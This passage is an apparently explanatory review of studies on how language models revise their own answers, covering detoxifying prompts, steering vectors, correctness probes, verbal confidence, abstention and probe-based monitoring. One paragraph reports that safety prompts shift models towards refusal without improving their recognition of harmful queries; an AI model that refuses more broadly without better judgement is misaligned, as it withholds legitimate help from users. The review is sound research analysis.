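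The levelling off makes it unlikely that each self-correction prompt gives an equal push with an equal effect. If we treat the toxicity score as a probability, the first round cut the odds of toxic text by a factor of 5.7. Four cuts of that size would have left the score at about 0.001. Later prompts must therefore push less or in other directions, or the remaining toxicity must be harder to reduce, perhaps because it comes from the text fragment that the model has to continue.

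In the injection experiment, the researchers added the average shift to the hidden states during an ordinary first request. This reproduced the effect of self-correction. In all six models, it lowered toxicity on the detoxification task more than the strong prompt did.

### The theory behind the first version

The study's first version, *An Explanation of Intrinsic Self-Correction via Linear Representations and Latent Concepts* (2025), covers only toxicity in one model but includes a theory of why a push in one direction would be enough.

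It starts from attention. At a position in the self-correction prompt, an attention head's output is a mixture of two parts:

output = α × (part from the prompt) + (1 − α) × (part from the earlier dialogue)

Here α is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. The definition of attention implies that the prompt affects the hidden state more when α is larger. Lee and colleagues then assume that a prompt shifts the final hidden state along directions that represent concepts, such as toxic and non-toxic. A shift along the toxicity direction changes the logits of all toxic tokens by one amount and those of all non-toxic tokens by another.

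Let r be the initial odds of a toxic token, and let S be the total push over all rounds, measured as the change in the logit gap between the two kinds of token. Then

P(toxic) = r × e⁻ˢ / (1 + r × e⁻ˢ)

If toxic tokens start with a probability of 20%, r is 0.25. Reducing that probability below 1% takes a total push of ln(0.25 × 99), or about 3.2. The paper's theorem gives a simpler but much stricter sufficient condition, which requires a push of 23.75 in this example.

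Two of the theorem's assumptions are hard to accept. One is that every token is either toxic or non-toxic regardless of context. The other is that the hidden state stays the same while the model writes its answer, so the model would draw every token from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption generally doesn't hold in practice. The theorem shows that a steady push on the hidden state would work, but experiments have to test whether prompts supply one.

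### Measuring before the model has written anything

The first version also measured the shift differently. Lee and colleagues took the final-layer state at the end of the self-correction prompt, just before the model starts its revision, and subtracted the state at the end of the previous answer. The model hasn't written any of the new answer at that point, so the new answer can't affect the measurement.

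They ran a version of Zephyr-7B on 500 text fragments for four rounds. They then multiplied the shifts by the output vectors of the 100 most toxic and 100 least toxic tokens in the vocabulary. Each product is how much the shift changes that token's logit, and the table gives the sum for each group.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt asks for non-toxic text** | | | | | |
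| Toxicity score | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Logit change, most toxic tokens | | −9.5 | −4.3 | −3.4 | 0.2 |
| Logit change, least toxic tokens | | −8.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Prompt asks for toxic text** | | | | | |
| Toxicity score | 0.130 | 0.322 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.397 |
| Logit change, most toxic tokens | | 106.4 | −20.9 | −14.1 | −8.1 |
| Logit change, least toxic tokens | | −10.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

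The first toxic prompt fits the theory well. It raised the logits of the most toxic tokens by about 1.06 each and lowered those of the least toxic by 0.10, so the probability of the most toxic tokens relative to the least toxic rose by a factor of about 3.2.

The first detoxifying prompt doesn't fit. It lowered both groups by almost the same amount, and since the softmax depends only on differences between logits, this hardly changes their relative probabilities. The gap is about 0.007 per token, or less than 1% in the odds. Yet this is the round in which toxicity fell by 44%. The gap was several times larger in rounds 2 and 3, when toxicity barely moved. (The whole decline from round 1 to round 4 is 0.009, about the same as the difference between the two sets of first answers, which came from the same model and the same request.)

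Later toxic prompts lowered the logits of toxic tokens, the opposite of the expected effect, even though the text stayed toxic. One possible reason is that the previous answer was already toxic, so the hidden state at its end already favoured toxic words, and almost any instruction after it would appear to move the state away from them.

Another explanation, from Lee and colleagues, is that in later rounds the model adapts its answer to the initial sentence. In one of their examples, a son rushes outside with a baseball bat, and over four rounds his purpose changes from confronting an intruder to defending his mother, then protecting her, and finally keeping her safe. The model kept rewriting even though there was little toxicity to remove.

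The measurement may also be taken at the wrong position. The prompt ends by telling the model to put its sentence after the word "Completion:", so the next token will usually be a formatting word. The prompt may not affect the choice between an insult and a milder word until the model reaches that choice, several tokens later. Averaging over the whole answer, as the later version does, would capture this effect, but the average would also reflect the words of the new answer.

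### Averaging over a cleaner text

A hidden state depends on the words at and before its position. If the revised answer has fewer insults than the first, its average hidden state will be less like that of toxic text, whatever caused the change.

Suppose one number in the hidden state stands for toxicity, and it is 1 for an insulting word and 0 for any other. "He is an idiot" averages 0.25 over its four words. If the revision is "He is often wrong", the average falls to 0, a shift of −0.25. All of this shift comes from the change of words, since in this example the prompt has no effect on the state of any given word.

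The average can fall even if the insult stays. If the model repeats "He is an idiot" and adds eight harmless words, one word in twelve is insulting and the average is 0.083. This is realistic, because Liu and colleagues found that Mistral 7B usually appended text to its earlier answer instead of removing the toxic phrase.

The choice of layer makes the objection stronger. Lee and colleagues measured alignment against final-layer states, which determine next-token probabilities. A model that writes cleaner text must have final-layer states that make cleaner words more likely, so finding a shift away from toxicity at this layer is close to restating that toxicity fell. A shift in an earlier layer, before the output is fixed, would be more informative.

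The two vectors are also computed in similar ways. The average prompt-induced shift is the average state of a set of less toxic texts minus that of a set of more toxic texts. A steering vector is computed the same way, apart from the sign. We should expect strong alignment between two toxicity vectors made from different texts. Using separate corpora shows that the toxicity direction is much the same across datasets, but it can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the text.

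The neutral prompt tests whether any second request, or simply a longer dialogue, moves the states away from toxicity. It can't be used to determine whether the shift comes entirely from the words. A more concise version of a toxic sentence is usually still toxic, so we would expect the neutral prompt to cause little movement along the toxicity direction whether or not the words explain the shift.

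A better control would use less toxic texts written without a self-correction prompt. Researchers could sample many first answers to the same request, pick pairs that differ in toxicity as much as the original and revised answers do, and compute the shift in hidden states from the more toxic answer to the less toxic one. If it looked the same as the shift after self-correction, the prompt would have no special role in the measured shift.

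### Holding the text fixed

The most direct solution is to compare hidden states for identical words. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this for ordinary instructions, such as one that makes a model sycophantic. They let the model write an answer y with the instruction in its input, then fed the same answer through the model without the instruction, and subtracted:

Δ(token) = h(token, with instruction) − h(token, without instruction)

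Since the words are the same both times, only the instruction can cause the difference. The equivalent test for self-correction would be to run the revised answer through the model after the detoxifying prompt and again after the neutral one.

Researchers found that instructions change hidden states, but very unevenly across tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was almost absent on some tokens and tended to be strongest at sentence markers and at points where the answer could have become more or less sycophantic. Averaging over the whole answer hides this pattern. If an instruction moves two tokens out of twenty by 5 units and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is 0.5, even though no token moved by that amount.

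Safety prompts are another example of fixed text. A safety prompt comes before the user's query, so it can change the query's hidden states, whereas a self-correction prompt comes after the answer and can't change the answer's hidden states. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that safety prompts move the hidden states of queries in a direction that makes refusal more likely, but don't clearly make the models better at recognising harmful queries. A self-correction prompt could similarly push hidden states in a consistent direction, making the model more cautious in general without improving its judgement.

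Much work on steering avoids the averaging problem by taking hidden states at one position. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes its steering vector from the final token of each input, before the model has answered. Lee and colleagues' first version was closer to this practice than their later one, but the position it used came before a formatting word. A prompt with a different ending would remove that drawback.

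### What the injection experiment adds

Injecting the direction into the hidden states partly answers the averaging objection. The model receives an ordinary first request, with no earlier answer to clean up and no instruction to revise, and its text still becomes less toxic. The direction can therefore change what the model writes, and isn't only an effect of the text being clean.

But the average shift is in effect a toxicity steering vector, so we would expect it to reduce toxicity even if prompts worked in some other way. The experiment shows that the shift is sufficient to produce less toxic text, but not that the prompt relies on it.

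Adding the same steering vector at every token can change a model's behaviour without reproducing the hidden states that an instruction produces. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the states produced by an instruction with those produced by various steering methods, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error with no steering. When they added the same vector at every token in a single layer, the error at that layer rose above 1, meaning the states were further from those of a prompted model than without steering. The model partly recovered in later layers.

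It is also not unusual for steering to outperform prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors for all layers to imitate an instruction. In two of three models, the vectors brought out the target personality traits more strongly than the instruction did, and the text was equally coherent.

Lee and colleagues' comparison with prompting is also biased towards injection, because they tried a range of layers and strengths and reported the best result. Suppose 20 settings were all as good as the prompt, with a true toxicity of 0.20 and a random error of 0.01 in each measurement. The best of them would score about 0.18 on average. Picking the best setting in this way could make injection win in all six models even if the two methods were equally good. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of texts and testing them on another would remove this bias.

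A strong enough vector may also damage the text, and broken sentences can get a low toxicity score. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore compared methods at the same level of coherence. In Llama-3.2-3B, a simple difference-in-means vector scored 46.1 for the target traits at a coherence of 80, but 28.9 when its text had to be as coherent as prompted text, compared with 91.5 for the prompt.

Another gap is that the paper reports no injection of a random vector or of the shift from the neutral prompt. Without them, we can't tell how much of the fall in toxicity depends on the direction and how much comes from disturbing the model. Random vectors alone may be too easy a test. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models, and the researchers compared the vector for a target task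 with other vectors of the same length. These are the effects on the target task:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the target task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Structured comparison vectors | −0.316 to 0.085 (including random) | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random vector | | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the right vector worked. In Qwen, three vectors not specific to the task worked at least as well as the right one, which a comparison with only a random vector would not have shown. For self-correction, the natural comparison would be the shift produced by the neutral prompt, because it also comes from a model revising its own text.

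*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors from seven prompt formats on many datasets. All seven formats worked on average, but between 29% and 43% of examples moved in the opposite direction. The vectors had similar average effects, yet their cosine similarities with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The cosine between a hidden-state shift and a steering vector is therefore a poor guide to whether they have similar effects.

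### Removing the direction during revision

To test whether the prompt needs the direction, researchers would have to take it away while the model is revising. The standard method removes the part of the hidden state that lies along v:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / |v|²) × v

In the three-number example, the revised answer's average state h is (1, 3, 3) and v is (2, 0, −1). Their dot product h · v is −1 and |v|² is 5, so h′ = (1, 3, 3) + 0.2 × (2, 0, −1) = (1.4, 3, 2.8). The new state has no component along v, and its component at right angles to v is unchanged.

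If the researcher removes the direction at every position from the self-correction prompt onwards and the revised text is as toxic as the first answer, the prompt's effect depends on the direction. If toxicity still falls as much as usual, the prompt works through something else. The researcher should also remove the direction with the neutral prompt, because doing so could change how toxic the model's text is under any instruction.

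Patching is more precise. The researcher runs the same dialogue twice, once with the detoxifying prompt and once with a neutral prompt, and copies the hidden state at the end of one prompt into the other run. The question and first answer are identical in both runs and the model hasn't begun its revision, so the two states can differ only because of the prompt. If copying the full state transfers the effect, the researcher can try copying only its component along v. If that also works, it would be good evidence that the prompt acts through this one direction. If patching at the last prompt token fails, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model can still attend to the rest of the prompt while it writes.

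Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran several of these tests on a different behaviour. Before Llama-3.3-70B had written anything, a probe of its hidden states predicted with 87% accuracy which way it would respond to a request. Injecting the probe's direction raised the rate of one kind of response from 0% to 86%. Removing the direction cut that response's natural rate by more than half, while removing a random direction of the same length changed nothing. Removing a second direction, taken from a complementary set of requests, had an even stronger effect. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82.

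Lee and colleagues' evidence comes only from injecting a direction. Jalal-Kamali's experiment also removed the direction, and the removal shows that the model uses it in normal operation. Some of the behaviour survived, which suggests that the model also uses something else.

### Why mathematics may be different

Lee and colleagues suggest that their framework extends naturally to other effects of prompting. For mathematics, there are several reasons to doubt this.

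Unlike a detoxifying prompt, a request to find problems doesn't specify a property that the new text should have, so it gives the model no direction for the change. The model must first find the error, and the right direction depends on what it finds.

The theory also assumes that each token belongs to one of two groups. But "24" is right for the gift-bag problem and wrong for nearly every other problem, so no fixed direction can raise the logits of correct numbers.

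Averaging the shifts would then remove most of the information about how to correct each problem. Suppose the right corrections to four problems shift the hidden state by (0.2, 3, 0), (0.2, −3, 0), (0.2, 0, 3) and (0.2, 0, −3). The average is (0.2, 0, 0), because the large changes specific to each correction cancel out and only a small common part remains. That part might represent doubt or more careful working. Adding it could lead the model to check its steps more often, which is what experiments that steer backtracking try to do, but it couldn't supply the right number for a particular problem.

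Lee and colleagues' own theory is consistent with this. They expect weaker gains for concepts without a clear boundary, such as "good" and "not good". The boundary between "correct" and "incorrect" is clear to someone who knows the answers, but a model can't sort tokens into those categories without solving the problem.

Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar limit with formatting instructions. Some of these include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections a response must have, and a single direction for "use sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. Their all-layer method, trained to make the desired response more likely, beat prompting in one of four models when the test included instructions with such details, and in three when it didn't. For several kinds of instruction, moving the states along one direction barely reproduced the prompt's effect inside the model.

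Some direct evidence comes from mathematics, but it concerns first attempts, not revisions. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the hidden states that separates solutions with wrong answers from solutions with right ones, and subtracted it while two Qwen2.5 models worked on new problems. At the best of the five strengths tested, accuracy rose by 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter one, but the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. A separate test shows a larger gain for the bigger model, from 33% to 47%, but those percentages would fit a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain is two right answers.

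## Does a model represent that its answer is wrong, and does it use this?

Suppose a model has answered 18 dollars when the right answer is 24. A researcher may be able to use a probe to predict from the model's hidden states that 18 is wrong. The model may also be able to report the error, by stating low confidence or by answering no when asked whether 18 is right. And it may act on the error by replacing 18 when it revises. These are separate claims, because a probe can read a property from hidden states that doesn't influence the model's output, and a model can replace a wrong answer without detecting an error.

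### Predicting correctness from hidden states

Reasoning models often reach several answers within one response as they reconsider their work. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states encode whether these intermediate answers are correct. They started a new chunk of the response wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the answer key, and the researchers merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one. The probe used the final-layer hidden state at each chunk's last token to estimate the probability that the chunk's answer was right.

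The researchers trained a separate probe for each pairing of six open models and four benchmarks. Of the 24 probes they selected, 15 were linear. These are the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output:

| Benchmark | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
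| AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The hidden states contain information about correctness, at least in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report that their probes' expected calibration error (ECE) is below 0.1 overall, but their table has values up to 0.14. A low ECE also did not always mean that a probe was useful. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had an ECE of 0.03 but labelled almost every answer as right.

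Probes trained on MATH worked about as well on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.83, but reached only 0.63 on the logic puzzles. On AIME their ECE rose to 0.28. So these probes don't detect a general sign of error that looks the same in every domain.

A probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the information about correctness. But the probes had unequal amounts of training data, which limits the comparison. Llama gave one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259.

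They also used a probe to stop the reasoning early. When the estimated probability of a right answer passed 0.9, they cut off the response and took the current answer. Accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model generated 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it generated 24% fewer tokens and accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was worse, with about 82.5% accuracy compared to the probe's 87.4% for the same number of tokens. The model evidently kept working after its hidden states already contained good evidence that its answer was right. Early stopping saved computation, but it didn't correct wrong answers.

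### Verification without a trained probe

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, measured how hidden states change over the course of a solution. They took the states at the markers that open and close the model's reasoning and subtracted the first from the second, at every layer. They then averaged these changes over 10,000 right solutions and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones. To judge a new solution, they compared its change Δ with each average V:

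d(Δ, V) = (1/L) × Σₗ |Δₗ − Vₗ|

Here L is the number of layers. The method labels a solution right if its change is closer to the average for right solutions than to the average for wrong ones. For example, suppose there is one layer, each change consists of two numbers, and the averages are (2, 1) for right solutions and (0, 3) for wrong ones. A new solution with a change of (1.5, 1) is 0.5 from the first average and 2.5 from the second, so the method labels it right. The method uses no gradient training, but it needs 20,000 solutions with known outcomes.

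On AIME 2024, CLUE correctly classified 80.9% of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions as right or wrong, where calling every solution wrong would have scored 55%. It scored 81.1% for Polaris-4B, but calling every solution right would have scored 79.2%. On a mix of questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities, its accuracy was about 60% for both models.

Liang and colleagues also ranked 64 solutions to each problem and took a majority vote among the best 16. This raised Nemotron's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of 30. The larger DeepSeek-8B gained one problem.

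The ranking worked better with models trained by reinforcement learning than with models trained only to imitate good solutions. The researchers think this is because imitation training includes no wrong solutions. That is plausible, but the tests compared different models on only 30 problems, and the models differ in many ways besides their training method. One model's hidden states could also help rank another model's solutions, so some of the information must be available to any capable reader of the text.

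### Wrong answers or hard questions

A probe can predict errors without detecting whether a particular answer is wrong, because models get hard questions wrong more often. Suppose again that a test has 100 easier questions, of which a model gets 90% right, and 100 harder ones, of which it gets 30% right. A probe that identifies only which group a question belongs to could output 0.9 for the easier questions and 0.3 for the harder ones. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.81, about the same as the 0.82 that Zhang and colleagues found on GSM8K. But if the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe would give both the same score.

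Familiarity could have a similar effect. A model is more often right about famous people than obscure ones, so a probe that detects how well known a name is would predict correctness on trivia questions.

Some of the results on reasoning models fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at the end. The 65% isn't impressive in itself, because about 77% of the answers in the training data were right. At that earlier point the model hasn't written an answer, so the probe must be using something else, such as the difficulty of the problem or how promising the approach is. The improvement towards the end suggests that the probe also picks up something about the answer.

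The best test is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. CLUE's ranking comes close to this because all 64 solutions are for the same problem, so they don't differ in difficulty. The gain for Nemotron is therefore better evidence than any of the classification scores that the hidden states contain information about correctness. Other explanations are still possible. For example, wrong solutions are often longer, and a longer solution may change the hidden states more. Liang and colleagues don't compare their ranking with one based on length.

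A developer can still use information about difficulty to decide when to sample more answers or call in a person. But it is a poor basis for revision, because it doesn't distinguish the wrong answers to a hard question from the right ones.

### How a model computes the confidence it states

A model that reports its confidence could be reading off the probabilities of the tokens it chose, or it could be evaluating the answer in some other way. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered trivia questions in a few words. A new prompt then gave it the question, its answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

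The line break turned out to be important. It comes before the request for a rating, so its hidden state can't reflect that request. If changing that hidden state changes the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to its confidence before reaching the request.

When the researchers added the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases to this state, the rating rose, and when they subtracted it, the rating fell. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. The same change had no effect at the next token, but it worked again at the colon just before the rating, in later layers (30 to 35). The researchers also replaced the answer's tokens with average values, and the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break then recovered part of the lost confidence.

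These results could still mean that the line break stores the answer itself, not an evaluation of it. An experiment tested this by copying the line-break state from one question to another. The rating of a high-confidence case fell more when the copied state came from a low-confidence case than when it came from another high-confidence case. Since the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, the copied state seems to carry confidence from one case to the other.

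Finally, they blocked attention between positions to trace how the information travels. With a short prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect beyond the control. The researchers suggest that in the longer prompt the information travels through the many tokens in between. The evidence for a direct path is therefore clear for only one of the two prompts.

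Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the model's internal state at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token didn't affect the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

However, this evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. The additional 38% is information about what the model will report, and some of it could reflect familiarity with the topic or a habit of sounding sure about certain kinds of question.

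Training can also affect whether information in the hidden states reaches the model's answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether statements were true, including negated ones. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models that had only been pretrained didn't use this information in their answers. Later training fixed this. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, later training made their answers worse on average, although probes could separate the two kinds of text well. The models were judging supplied text rather than their own answers, but the results show that a model's failure to report something is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

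### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model can act on low confidence by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. They shifted Gemma's hidden states along a confidence direction. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

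The way the researchers found the direction makes the result less surprising. They compared cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases in which that preference was slight. The direction therefore contains the preference for answering over abstaining, so adding it should change how often the model abstains. Using a direction from the first phase of the experiment, when the model couldn't abstain, would be a stronger test.

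Other evidence from the study doesn't have this problem. In all four models, confidence measured before the model had the option to abstain predicted which questions it would later decline, even after controlling for question difficulty. Stated confidence and token probabilities each improved the prediction.

Acting on confidence helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. In Gemma, a probe of the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. When GPT-4o was allowed to decline questions, it declined 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

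### From detecting an error to revising the answer

The most direct evidence on revision comes from a third study by the same group, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions. The model first judged whether each answer was correct and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

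We can estimate from the reported McNemar statistic of 202 that this gain of 3.7 points came from Gemma fixing about 310 answers and spoiling about 43. That is a fix rate of about 18% and a keep rate of about 99%. The model ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The second prompt differed from the first and could have changed some answers by itself, but there is no obvious reason why it would fix seven times as many answers as it spoiled.

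| | Right first answers | Wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 98% | 68% |
| Judged wrong | 2% | 32% |

Gemma missed most of its errors, but these rates and its starting accuracy of 75.5% imply that about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

The model's judgment also correlated with whether it changed its answer. Among wrong answers, Gemma changed 97% of those it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. This is consistent with Gemma acting on its judgment, but that judgment was already in the dialogue, so Gemma may have been following its written "no" rather than an internal signal. Replacing the "no" with a "yes" before the revision would distinguish these two explanations.

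Rejecting its first answer made Gemma more likely to change it. But only about 28 to 40% of the changed answers were right, and the share was similar whether or not Gemma had rejected the first answer.

The researchers also probed the hidden state at the line break after the answer. The probe predicted Gemma's verdict on its answer with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of stated confidence, token probabilities and actual correctness. That verdict is the model's own judgment, which can be wrong. When the researchers tried to predict which changed answers would be correct, the AUROC was 0.614, compared with 0.475 from confidence and token probabilities. This improvement is too small to support a strong claim that the model represents whether it can fix an error.

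Gemma was worse at rejecting its own wrong answers than wrong answers the researchers supplied. Its d′, the distance between right and wrong answers in standard deviations, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible supplied answers, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A model's own errors are presumably hard to detect because they are the answers it finds most plausible. Experiments with planted errors will therefore tend to overstate how well models detect their own.

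### Critiques as rewards

*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats a self-correction dialogue as a question followed by several answers, each with a score from the model's critique. The paper proves that a transformer with suitable weights can use these scored answers to improve its next one. The transformer's layers carry out the same calculation as a training step on a ranking task, while its weights stay fixed.

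A simplified version has answers that are single numbers. Let w be the answer that the model currently favours, and let s(y) = −(w − y)² measure how well an answer y agrees with it. If the critique ranks one answer above another, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(s(better) − s(worse))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Each step moves w in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose the right answer is 2, the model favours w = 1, and the dialogue contains the answers 1 and 2. If the critique correctly ranks 2 above 1, a step of size 0.5 moves w from 1 to 1.73. If it ranks 1 above 2, the same step moves w to 0.73, further from the right answer.

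The calculation treats accurate and inaccurate critiques alike, so the improvement depends on the critiques being reasonably accurate. The theory doesn't explain where accurate critiques come from. It also shows only that a transformer could work this way, not that trained language models do.

Gemma's trivia results fit the condition, since most of the answers it rejected were wrong and its accuracy rose. They also suggest that the simple version leaves out how a model finds a better answer. When answers are numbers on a line, ranking two of them shows which direction to move, but rejecting "Paris" as the answer to a trivia question doesn't show which city is right, so the model has to find it by other means.

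### Using a probe to decide when to intervene

If a model doesn't make good use of a signal in its hidden states, a developer could read the signal with a probe and step in when an answer is probably wrong. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tried this on mathematics problems. A model paused while solving a problem and wrote questions about its reasoning. A second copy of the same model usually answered one of them, and the first copy then rewrote the current step. Because the researchers trained the probe on answers marked right or wrong, this is aided correction, even though both copies had the same information.

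The probe compared hidden states before and after the model wrote a question, and estimated how often the solution would end in a right answer. Without access to the second copy's reply, it had a Brier score of 0.121 to 0.157 for the Qwen3 models. In the most selective version, the intervention happened only if a separate model trained to score reasoning steps also gave the step a low score.

This version intervened in 539 cases, and the model's majority answer had been wrong in 277 of them (51%). That selection was fairly good, since only 21.1% of the cases were wrong when the researchers intervened on nearly every problem. But based on the reported results, the interventions raised accuracy by only 0.2 points overall. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points where the first answer had been wrong and fell by 7.4 points where it had been right.

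Luo and colleagues describe this as a gap between detection and recovery. Resampling the answer without the intervention would also produce gains and losses that cancel out, so the intervention may have done little more than make the model try again.

The second copy's replies suggest why. A probe can pick a good moment for feedback, but the second copy has to supply the content. In the MATH-500 runs without extended reasoning, about 25% of its replies confirmed the first copy's work, only 6% corrected it, and most of the rest did neither.

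The probe's score also correlated with the difficulty of the problem, and the procedure intervened most often on AIME, the hardest of the three benchmarks. We would expect this outcome if the probe mainly detects hard problems. The developer learns where errors are likely, and the model gets another attempt at a problem it often gets wrong.

### Trying to correct errors from the inside

Another option is to change the hidden states directly. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action. A probe of the hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written responses flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The researchers call this 53-point difference a gap between knowledge and action.

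AUROC and the share of hazards flagged are different measures, so subtracting one from the other isn't strictly meaningful. However, if the probe's scores roughly follow bell curves, the gap would be about the same size when both are measured by the share of hazards flagged. The probe would then flag about 97% of them at the model's own false-alarm rate.

The scoring matters more. The software searched for keywords and missed some recommendations of urgent action, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. With better software, the share of hazards flagged rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, which removes about half of the gap.

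The probe's score may also partly reflect how the cases were written. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would have an AUROC of about 83%, so the source could explain much of the 98.2%, but not all of it. Testing the probe on the physician's cases alone would remove this problem.

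The probe also read the description of the patient before the model had written a response, so it detected a hazard in the input, not an error in the output. To study the errors themselves, the researchers compared hidden states for hazards that the model flagged with those for hazards that it missed. The direction between the two groups separated them with an AUROC of 0.814, apparently on the same cases used to find it.

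They then tried several ways to correct the missed hazards. One method, concept steering, used a second model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of labelled medical concepts that researchers can switch on or off.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Concept steering, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
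| Steering towards flagged cases, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering towards flagged cases, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only strong steering clearly corrected more answers than it made wrong, and it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The table covers only hazardous cases, and a direction that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would also correct missed hazards. To interpret this result, we would need to know how many harmless cases the strong steering newly flagged.

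Another method broke the hidden states into thousands of features and set the 20 most associated with hazards to fixed high values. This changed none of the model's outputs, and neither did doing the same to random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. An effect of exactly zero in every condition could also mean the intervention was too weak or wasn't working as intended.

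Despite these failures, the model's hidden states may still contain the information needed to correct its errors. The researchers mostly changed one layer at a time, and the directions they used may not be the ones that drive the output. They suggest leaving the output unchanged and using the probe as a separate monitor that flags suspicious cases for a person to review. The probe would then only have to predict which cases need attention, whether or not the model uses the same information.

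## What happens inside a model that corrects itself without being asked?

Reasoning models often reconsider their work mid-response without being told to. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, give an example from a competition problem whose correct answer is 107. After proposing nearly 30 answers, the model wrote that it thought the answer was 107, then added, "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller."

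When a model corrects itself without being asked, it is backtracking. Unlike in self-correction, no prompt starts a new turn. The model is still writing its response when something in the text so far or in its hidden states makes a word such as "wait" or "but" likely to come next. Researchers have also used "correct" for something that happens between a model's layers, before it produces any tokens.

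### Correction between layers

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of open models, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the hidden state. Suppose one layer adds (2, 1) and the next adds (−1, 1). The second layer cancels half of the first number and doubles the second, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is −0.32. In the real models, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

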